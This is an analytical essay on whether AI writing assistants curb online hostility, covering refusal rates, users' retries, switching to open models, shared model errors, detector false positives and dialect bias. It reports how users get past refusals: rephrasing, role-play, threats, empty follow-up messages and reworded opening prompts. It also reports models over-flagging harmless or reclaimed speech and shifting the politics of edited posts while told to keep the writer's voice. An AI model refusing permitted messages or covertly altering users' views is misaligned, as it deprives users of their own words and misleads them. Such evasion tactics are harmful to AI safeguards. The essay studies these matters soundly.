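Reach has to be measured as the share of hostile messages written with an assistant, because the people who write most of these messages may use assistants more or less than others do. On LinkedIn, the people who use AI most seem to avoid subjects that often cause quarrels. Wu, Ng and colleagues scored 995,629 posts for signs of AI writing in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026). Among authors with at least two posts, the fifth who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who used it least. However, most political posts aren't hostile, and people on LinkedIn write under their own names where employers can see them.

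Research on personality suggests otherwise. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study that measured AI use from people's web browsing histories instead of their own estimates. It found that most people rarely used AI, and that those with "dark" personality traits, such as narcissism, callousness and a readiness to manipulate others, used it more. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Behaviors* cites evidence that a related trait, sadism, is the best predictor of aversive behaviour online.

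These studies don't show that heavy users of AI are more hostile. If a trait correlated at 0.2 with AI use and 0.4 with trolling, and nothing else connected AI use to trolling, the two would correlate at only 0.08. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* calls research on personality and problematic AI use notably scarce. Browsing histories leave out phone apps, and none of these studies measured whether people used AI to write something hostile.

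Selection could still change q considerably. Among the Nigerian users, the most hateful quarter posted at least 72% of the hateful messages. If this quarter put 10% of their messages through an assistant and everyone else put 30%, the average user would put 25% through one, as in the opening example, but assistants would reach only about 16% of hateful messages. With the other factors unchanged, q would fall from 7% to 4.4%, and the mean cascade at R = 0.9 would be 7.2 messages instead of 6.1.

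People who want help with an insult may also choose an assistant that provides it. Suppose half of all users use a strict assistant that withholds 90% of the hostile messages it recognises, and the other half use a permissive one that withholds 10%. If the two assistants received equal shares of the hostile messages, together they would withhold 50% of those they recognised. If the permissive assistant received three quarters of the messages, that figure would drop to 30%, and q would fall from 7% to 4.2%.

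Whether users sort themselves in this way is unknown, but there are hints from another kind of disallowed text. WildChat is a collection of conversations from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found sexual or similarly explicit content in 43.5% of WildChat's requests for stories. They suggest that the site may have attracted people who wanted to make disallowed requests anonymously.

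### After a refusal

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil an identical one in another. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer to a nearly identical request, and adjusting statistically for the remaining differences. The results were precise for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

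By a rough count from the published tables, users sent another message after about 14% of refusals. Of the messages that contained text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% tried to break the model's rules, for example through role-play, manipulation or threats, compared with 6.5% after the model had answered. About one refusal in ten therefore led to a further written attempt in the same conversation.

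In one large group of conversations with GPT-3.5, 41% of the follow-ups to refusals were empty messages, which made the model respond again. In a spot check, the model often produced what it had just refused.

Kireyev's method can't track users who start a new conversation, which seems to be the more common way of trying again. Deshmukh and colleagues linked similar story requests across conversations. For 94.2% of the revised requests, the earlier version was in a different conversation. When a sensitive request was refused, 17% of users' next prompts repeated it word for word, compared with 8% when it was answered. The average user succeeded with about 36% of the repeats that followed a refusal. Among users who tried repeating requests both in the same conversation and in a new one, repeats succeeded 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% of the time in a new one.

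A model's refusal rate per request can overstate how many messages it stops, because users can try again. In Kireyev's data, ten conversations began with an identical request, and the model refused nine times and complied once. If each attempt independently had a 90% chance of being refused, a user who tried five times would succeed 41% of the time. If the chance of refusal were 50%, a user who tried twice would succeed 75% of the time.

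Many users also anticipate a refusal. In each series of revised prompts, Deshmukh and colleagues looked for the first one that tried to get round the model's rules. In 83% of cases it was the opening prompt. Someone who expects an assistant to refuse to write an insult might ask from the start for a "firm complaint" about the new families. A refusal log would not show this displacement, because the assistant would not have refused anything.

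### Writing it without the assistant

Most people can't write a long story as quickly as a chatbot, so a user whose request for one fails has a reason to keep trying. An insult takes seconds to type, so people whose assistant declines to write one may retry less often than these users did, but may write the message themselves much more often.

The closest evidence on unaided writing comes from Twitter's prompts, which let users post the original reply with one tap. About 16% of prompts led users to cancel the reply or make it non-toxic. If an assistant's refusals were no more effective, the last factor would be 0.16 instead of 0.7. This change alone would lower q from 7% to 1.6%, and the mean cascade at R = 0.9 would be 8.7 messages.

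An assistant's refusal should work somewhat better than a prompt when the user has no draft. A resident who wants 400 words on why the new families should leave would have to write them herself, and she might not bother. If she only wants to call them filthy, she can easily type that without help. Displacement is therefore probably most common for short insults, and assistants probably have the most influence over long hostile posts.

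If an assistant refuses and the user writes the message alone, it might still get less attention than an AI-assisted one. Wu and colleagues compared LinkedIn posts by the same author and found 1.5% more reactions and comments for every increase of 0.1 in a post's AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, or about 16% over the whole scale. Most of the difference was associated with AI-assisted posts being longer and containing fewer links. The study did not cover hostile posts or count reshares, so the advantage may not apply to insults.

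### Switching to another model

A user can also take the request to a model that refuses less. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) notes that small open models such as Google's Gemma run on a user's own computer, which makes it easy for anyone online to alter text with AI. Once someone has downloaded the model, no company can observe or restrict how it is used. Some open models write abuse on request without modification, as in the simulated debates.

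Neither study of chatbot logs could observe people switching to another product, so there is no good estimate of how many do. Someone whose assistant has just refused a request knows exactly what to look for elsewhere, unlike the participants in the browser-extension trial.

The effort of switching to another model should matter most to people who rarely write anything hostile. Hardly anyone would install a model to insult a neighbour once, but an hour of setup adds almost no time per message for someone running a campaign of thousands. Since a few accounts produce most hostile content, even a small number of people switching could cancel much of the reduction that assistants achieve.

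How an assistant declines might also affect displacement. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites several studies in which users preferred refusals that gave explanations and offered alternatives over bare denials. If the assistant offers the resident a complaint about noise without the insult, sending that draft takes less work than typing her own version. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, people who chose from suggested replies picked ones that agreed with the other person 49% of the time and ones that disagreed 21% of the time. But these were strangers discussing cats, oats and a basic income, and a resident who wants to hurt someone may reject a polite draft.

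### What developers gain or lose

Users dislike refusals, and companies compete for users' approval. Kireyev cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots. Refusing on ethical grounds reduced a chatbot's win rate from 36% to 8%.

Declining to write insults may still end few conversations with a general-purpose assistant, because most people ask for other things. If it refused 1% of conversations for hostility, and each refusal reduced the chance of a further message by ten percentage points, only one conversation in 1,000 would end early because of a refusal. Role-play and companion apps would lose more conversations, because their users make risky requests more often. Kireyev points out that companies which build such apps on another company's model can't adjust how often it refuses. They would have to switch models, which would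 also change the quality, speed and price of the service.

Users also have a reason to put more of their writing through assistants, which would extend the assistants' reach. In Wu and colleagues' data, LinkedIn users whose AI use rose by at least 0.1 on the scale between the first and second half of their posting history received 5.6% more reactions and comments per post and posted 10.7% more often. Those whose AI use fell by as much received 6.4% fewer reactions and comments per post. The heaviest AI users also asked readers to share in 5.6% of their posts, compared with 2.2% for the lightest users. These are correlations, and people who start to take LinkedIn seriously may change several habits at once. If assistants do increase output, an assistant that doesn't restrain hostility would help hostile users post more hostile content.

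A platform that publishes posts has different interests from a company that only sells an assistant, because the platform may lose readers who dislike what others post. TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn regrets its own AI tools* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's AI investments helped increase subscriptions and advertising revenue, but its writing tools led to a wave of low-quality posts. In July 2026, LinkedIn announced that it was ending its tool for improving posts after more than two years, and added a button that lets readers flag a post as "AI slop".

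More than a million people used LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button in its first two weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). LinkedIn told users that they were seeing 40% less of what it classified as slop than a few weeks earlier. Readers' complaints can therefore persuade a platform to give up a popular assistant, but these complaints were about bland and repetitive writing, not hostility.

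The change could even reduce restraint. LinkedIn's old tool rewrote posts and might have softened insults in them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that its replacement, a proofreader, corrects posts without changing the user's voice. Unless LinkedIn adds a separate rule about hostile content, the proofreader will correct spelling but leave insults in place.

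## One model behind many users: multiplied effects and shared mistakes

When LinkedIn replaced its writing tool with a proofreader, it changed the help every user of the tool received. The formulas for cascades assume that restraining nodes decide independently, but many assistants run on the same few models. If one assistant mistakes the post about the new families for an ordinary complaint, others on the same model probably will too.

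Suppose assistants are present at a fifth of all decisions to share, recognise half of all hostile posts and hold back everything they recognise. If each assistant judges each copy independently, they prevent 10% of the shares of every post. At R = 0.9, the mean cascade falls from 10 messages to 5.3. If they all run on one model that recognises either every copy of a post or none, they prevent 20% of the shares of half the posts and none of the shares of the rest. The mean cascade then falls only to 6.8 messages, because the posts the model misses spread as far as before.

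Shared mistakes can also block harmless messages. If twelve neighbours' assistants each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly holding back a family's complaint, at least one would almost certainly pass it on. If all twelve always made the same decision because they shared a model, there would be a 5% chance that none passed it on. Real assistants that share a model fall between these cases, because copies of a model generate text partly at random and work under different instructions.

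### How a small edit adds up

Many small edits in the same direction can also have a larger effect than any one of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues model a network in which an AI edits what people's neighbours see. Theirs is a model of opinion, not of hostility. Each person holds an opinion x between 0 (against something) and 1 (in favour), and updates it at every step:

x_i(t + 1) = λ × x_i(0) + (1 − λ) × Σ W_ij × y_j(t)

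Here x_i(0) is person i's starting opinion, and y_j(t) is contact j's opinion as it appears after the AI's edit. W_ij is the weight person i gives to contact j, and each person's weights add up to 1. In the immunization models λ stood for infectiousness, but here it means stubbornness, the weight people give to their own starting opinion, so at λ = 1 nobody changes their mind.

In the simplest version, the edit is

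y = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where m is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit and ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls every text. In effect, the AI acts like an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes position.

The one-off bias is the average change when the AI edits everybody's starting opinion once. If all people are equally stubborn and have the same total influence on others, the average opinion eventually shifts by the one-off bias multiplied by

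(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, this is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6. If the average opinion starts at 0.40 and the AI pulls it towards 0.60, one round of edits raises the average by 0.04, but it eventually settles at about 0.46.

The multiplier is the sum of a geometric series, as is the size of a cascade. People take on 70% (1 − λ) of the first edit's bias. When they pass that change on, 80% (m) of it survives the next edit and their contacts take on 70% of what remains, so each round adds 56% as much as the one before. The multiplier exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. At λ = 0.5 and m = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.83, so the final shift is smaller than the bias of a single edit.

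Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinions about abortion on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users. A random 60% of users had their posts edited by Google's Gemma 3, with the simulated edits based on changes the model had made to real texts. Across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority. In the simple formula, a multiplier of 8.9 requires λ to be about 0.1 or less, which means people would have to give their contacts about nine times as much weight as their own starting opinion.

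Treating x as the hostility of a person's messages extends this model beyond its own findings. Suppose an assistant removes a fifth of the hostility from everything people write (m = 0.8 and ν = 0). At λ = 0.3, people's own drafts eventually become 32% less hostile, and what their neighbours read becomes 45% less hostile. But λ = 0.3 assumes people follow what they read quite closely. In the browser-extension trial on Twitter, a 1% drop in the toxicity people saw reduced the toxicity of what they wrote by roughly 0.34% to 0.57%. If 1 − λ is between 0.34 and 0.57, neighbours read 27% to 37% less hostility. If only a tenth of messages pass through an assistant, that reduction shrinks to 3% to 5%.

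Hostility may also not average out the way opinions do. Nine polite messages don't cancel one threat.

### Edits that lean the same way

The bias in these simulations came from an experiment in which Tsirtsis and colleagues told nine models to draft and improve posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored how far each text supported or opposed its topic. The models still shifted posts politically, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Gemma 3 shifted posts towards support on every topic except atheism.

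Models from different companies were mostly biased in the same direction, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same text. A model's stated opinions are an unreliable guide to how it will bias its edits. When the models were asked directly, their answers favoured atheism, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. A developer who wants an assistant to remove insults without changing the politics would therefore have to compare texts before and after editing.

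Human readers notice such changes too. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 people in Britain write paragraphs about political issues and then edit AI versions of them. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed 3.7 points less angry with AI help, but 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. No two of the three models shifted the same trait significantly in opposite directions.

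A message can therefore sound calmer and still take a harder line. In a follow-up experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the position they argued for than unassisted paragraphs did. If an assistant turned the post about the new families into a confident argument for keeping such people out, it might offend fewer residents but persuade more of them.

One line in a company's instructions can also change which views an assistant favors in its answers to every user. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature and had Grok, the model behind it, explain 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Its explanations supported the view in the anti-abortion posts more often than the view in the abortion-rights posts. By removing the guidelines in X's instructions one at a time, the researchers traced the difference to a line that asked for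 "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test used old posts on a single topic, but a line about insults would reach all users of a feature just as quickly. A company could therefore introduce restraint easily, but a badly worded rule would affect the whole platform.

### One signal can crowd out many judgements

Assistants that label or summarise posts can also influence how people judge them. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, studied labels that predict whether a news story is true. In their model, people judge the story one after another. Each has a private impression, sees the same AI label and sees the judgements of everyone before them. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on its accuracy:

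weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

If private impressions are right 70% of the time and the label 85% of the time, the label weighs about twice as much as one impression. The first person should follow the label even if it contradicts her own impression. The second person then learns nothing new from her judgement, so he follows the label as well, and so does everyone after him. A hundred people may agree, but their agreement adds no evidence to the label, and nobody corrects the label if it is wrong.

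A label that is less accurate than people's own impressions gives one side a head start but doesn't decide the outcome. When those impressions are right 70% of the time, the group eventually corrects a wrong label in 62% of cases and keeps a correct one in 89%.

Real people give labels less weight than they should according to the calculation. Lu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 480 sequences of 11 judgements, in which the label was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions were right only slightly more often than chance. The average participant gave the label about half the weight of their own impression. The label still counted as much as three to six other participants' judgements, and about a fifth of participants belonged to a group that trusted it at least as much as themselves.

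A label that marks posts as hostile might work similarly, although there is often no agreed answer for people to converge on. If everyone in the residents' group reads summaries that describe a furious post as hateful, ten complaints about it may all reflect one model's verdict, and the group's moderator would be wrong to count them as ten independent judgements.

Giving different people different models would help, at least in theory. When Lu and colleagues simulated a group in which some people trusted the AI too much and others too little, independent predictions for each person raised the share of correct outcomes from 85% to 99%. But models from different companies are far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Forecasting is a different task from judging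 insults, and some answers may have been in the models' training data, but the result suggests that models from different companies should not be counted as separate opinions.

Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off when everyone uses it, because its failures coincide. Future models may also learn from text that current models have altered. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) model an AI that retrains on information from the people it influences, and find that errors die out only if a single amplification factor is below 1. If assistants removed most furious complaints from the next model's training text, that model might treat the remaining ones as more unusual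 than they are.

### Messages that are hard to classify

The post about the "filthy" families is clearly hostile, but many messages are harder to classify, which makes shared mistakes matter more.

Suppose the daughter of one of the families copies the insult into the group and adds that nobody should talk about her mother like that. Her message contains the whole insult, but it isn't hostile because she is condemning the insult. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four current models the English version of HateCheck, which has 3,728 short test messages. One, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly labelled as hateful 27 of 173 messages that quoted or mentioned hate to challenge it. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the quotation but objected to the words anyway. An assistant with this fault would hold back some messages from people defending the daughter,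 along with messages from the people who insulted her family.

Slurs are difficult to moderate because some of the people they target use them with pride or affection. HateCheck includes both "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you", and only the second is hostile. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, note that the four systems in the original 2021 test correctly cleared only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs. Current models make far fewer mistakes overall, but they still misjudge some of these uses. Of the 13 harmless messages about Black people that GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged in Wang and Song's test, eight used reclaimed slurs.

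An assistant often knows who is speaking, which can correct some errors in how it judges a text but can also cause others. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes changed their verdict on a text when it contained signs of the speaker's ethnicity, and that they did so more often for some ethnicities than for others. Larger models changed their verdicts less often.

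The definition of hostile content is too broad because it covers any message that attacks a person, including furious criticism of an official, such as "The mayor lied to us about the school and should be ashamed to show his face." If assistants held back such criticism, they would protect powerful people from complaints about what they did. A better rule would separate attacks on someone's conduct from attacks on their worth as a person. It would allow the sentence about the mayor but not a post calling him vermin. Calling him a coward would be a borderline case.

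This disagreement about definitions explains most of the errors that all four models shared in Wang and Song's test. All four gave the "wrong" answer on 26 messages, when independent errors would have produced about three. Of these 26 messages, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts such messages as not hateful because they don't target a protected group, but under the broader definition of hostility, the models were mostly right.

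A call to protest can be angry, name a target and urge a crowd to act without being hostile. "Everyone to the town hall at six, and nobody leaves until they answer us" is an ordinary political message. If the writer replaces the town hall with the address of families new to the town, it becomes a threat. The two versions differ by a few words, so a model has to consider what the message would lead people to do.

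Current systems often fail to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems on this task in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker. Even the more capable systems did little better than chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

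Adding a definition of hate speech to the instructions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wang and Song tested models on sentences that were identical except for which of seven groups they named. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and tended to describe them as personal dislike. Adding HateCheck's definition, which explicitly covers sex, reduced the gap to 6.7 points, but the change was too small to be statistically significant.

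The definition did make a difference for immigrants. It covers national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points when the model was given the definition. Its explanations included statements that immigrants were not on the list. A developer who made the same omission could weaken protection for the new families in every chat where the assistant was active.

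### Why most flagged messages can be harmless

Even an accurate detector can flag more harmless messages than hostile ones when hostile messages are rare. If 2% of 10,000 messages are hostile, an assistant that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 180 of the 200 hostile messages and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only 27% of the messages it flags are hostile.

The result depends heavily on where people use the assistant. In a bitter thread where 30% of messages are hostile, the same detector is right in about 89% of the cases it flags. To reach 90% where only 2% of messages are hostile, it would have to cut the share of non-hostile messages it flags from 5% to about 0.2%.

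Published tests can hide this problem because they often contain equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial services in 2024. On one collection of online comments, Amazon's service caught 92% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the others. About half the comments were toxic, so about 92% of its flags were right. If only 2% had been toxic, 20% of its flags would have been right. Google's service wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless comments. These services may have changed since then. *HateDay* (2024) also found that detectors did much worse on 240,000 randomly chosen tweets than on standard test sets.

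The harm from wrongly flagging a message as hostile depends on what the assistant does next. Asking "Send this anyway?" takes a second of the user's time, but if the assistant leaves a family's complaint out of a neighbour's summary, neither the family nor the neighbour may ever find out. An error rate that is acceptable when the assistant asks can therefore be far too high when it silently omits content.

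Detectors also disagree with each other, so what gets through depends on which one an assistant uses. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems' average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 to 0.94. When a sentence praised Black people but referred to them with a slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of at least 0.855, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave at most 0.142.

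Scores don't mean the same thing in every system, so these gaps somewhat overstate the disagreement. Newer models have also replaced several of those in the test. But because the systems do disagree, a developer could have a second model check a message before an assistant withholds it, which would catch mistakes that the two don't share.

### Dialect

Wrong flags affect some users more than others. In 2019 research cited by Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues trained models on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The models were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. The labels were part of the problem, since people who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that one popular toxicity detector still gave text in this dialect toxicity scores 1.8 times as high,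 on average, as those for text in standard American English.

If the assistant in the earlier example wrongly flagged 10% of a group's harmless messages instead of 5%, only 16% of that group's flagged messages would be hostile. The errors would also keep affecting the same people. If the model flags messages because of a writer's dialect, every assistant that uses it may hold hers back, whereas a message held back by a random mistake would probably get past the next assistant.

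A more lenient threshold for the dialect would reduce these errors but might also let through more abuse written in it and aimed at its speakers. Sabadin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should measure wrongful flags and missed abuse together.

Softening also has a drawback for these writers. Developers often train assistants with reward models, which score possible answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that such models often gave lower scores to African American Language and steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the user had written in the dialect. If someone asks an assistant to remove an insult from her message, the new version may no longer sound like her.

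### Anger that exposes wrongdoing

When a landlord has ignored a broken heater all winter, the tenant's only power over him may be to tell everyone how angry she is. Her anger shows other people that the problem is serious and may win their support. If an assistant rewrites her complaint as a polite request, they may assume she can wait. This is a reason not to tone down angry messages, even when the assistant changes none of the facts.

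Assistants' mistakes can have a larger effect when many people share a model. Protests, like riots, depend on early joiners, and the threshold models apply to both. Suppose a tenth of people use assistants that wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages. If the assistants made mistakes independently, they would stop only about 0.5% of people from passing on a call to protest. If they all used a model that wrongly flagged the call as a threat, they would stop 10%, which can be enough to prevent a large cascade on a network close to its tipping point.

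The best reply is that an assistant should restrain hostility but not anger. It can keep the tenant's accusation, her evidence and her fury, and question only a slur against the landlord's religion, which her complaint doesn't need. AI help may even strengthen the complaint, since readers in Röttger and colleagues' study found AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and more informative.

That reply is convincing as a principle, but current assistants don't follow it reliably. Writers in the same study seemed less angry when they had AI help, although nobody had asked for a calmer tone. Chains of AI agents that relayed posts also muted strong emotions. A drop of 3.7 points out of 100 is small for one message, but it shifts everyone's complaints in the same direction.

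A developer could reduce the risk by restraining only clear threats and dehumanising insults. If this narrower rule caught only half of hostile messages but wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the others, about 67% of flagged messages would be hostile, instead of 27%. The assistant would hold back 49 harmless messages in 10,000 instead of 490, but it would prevent only slightly more than half as much hostility as under the broader rule. That trade-off seems acceptable when the assistant omits content silently. The broader rule is easier to defend if the assistant only asks a question that the user can dismiss.

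### Whose message is it?

Another objection, which applies even if the assistant never makes a mistake, is that the message belongs to the user. An adult is allowed to be rude to a neighbour, and a person who asks a tool to send something hasn't asked it to judge the content. Refusals are also a heavier burden on users who can't write without the assistant than on those who write the local language fluently and can type the insult themselves.

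An assistant that declines to write a message doesn't forbid it, as long as the user can easily write it another way. But the easier the alternatives are, the less the refusal achieves, and if assistants come to handle most messages, a refusal will be closer to a ban. The people who receive the message also have interests, and the new families never agreed to the assistant helping to insult them. Their interests justify declining to write the insult, but not secretly changing what the user wrote.

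A better approach is for the assistant to offer a calmer draft beside the original and let the user choose. That way, nobody sends words they haven't seen, and a user whose anger is justified can ignore the suggestion. The assistant can still decline to write threats.

How freely users make this choice depends partly on the design. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edited only 23% of the AI drafts, even though their instructions were to make changes until the text reflected their opinion. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Warnings that AI might make their views seem more extreme changed neither their editing nor their preferences. By contrast, people who saw Twitter's prompts sent their own reply unchanged 69% of the time.

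The two groups differed in more than the design. Röttger and colleagues' writers were explaining an opinion to strangers, while the Twitter users were in the middle of an argument and could send their own text with one tap. But people seem inclined to send whatever text is in front of them. An assistant that shows its own version first will probably make more messages calmer, but it will respect users' intentions less than one that starts with their words. Highlighting every change would make the first design more honest, although the warnings failed, which suggests that information alone may not lead many people to restore their own words.

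Making the draft more faithful also makes it less appealing to writers. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't work. Generating several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that competes for users has little reason to make that change.

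The user's choice also doesn't help people who read only summaries, unless the summaries include a note about what was left out. Having several assistants to choose from would give writers and readers more control and limit the damage from any one model's mistakes, but it would also make refusals easier to avoid.
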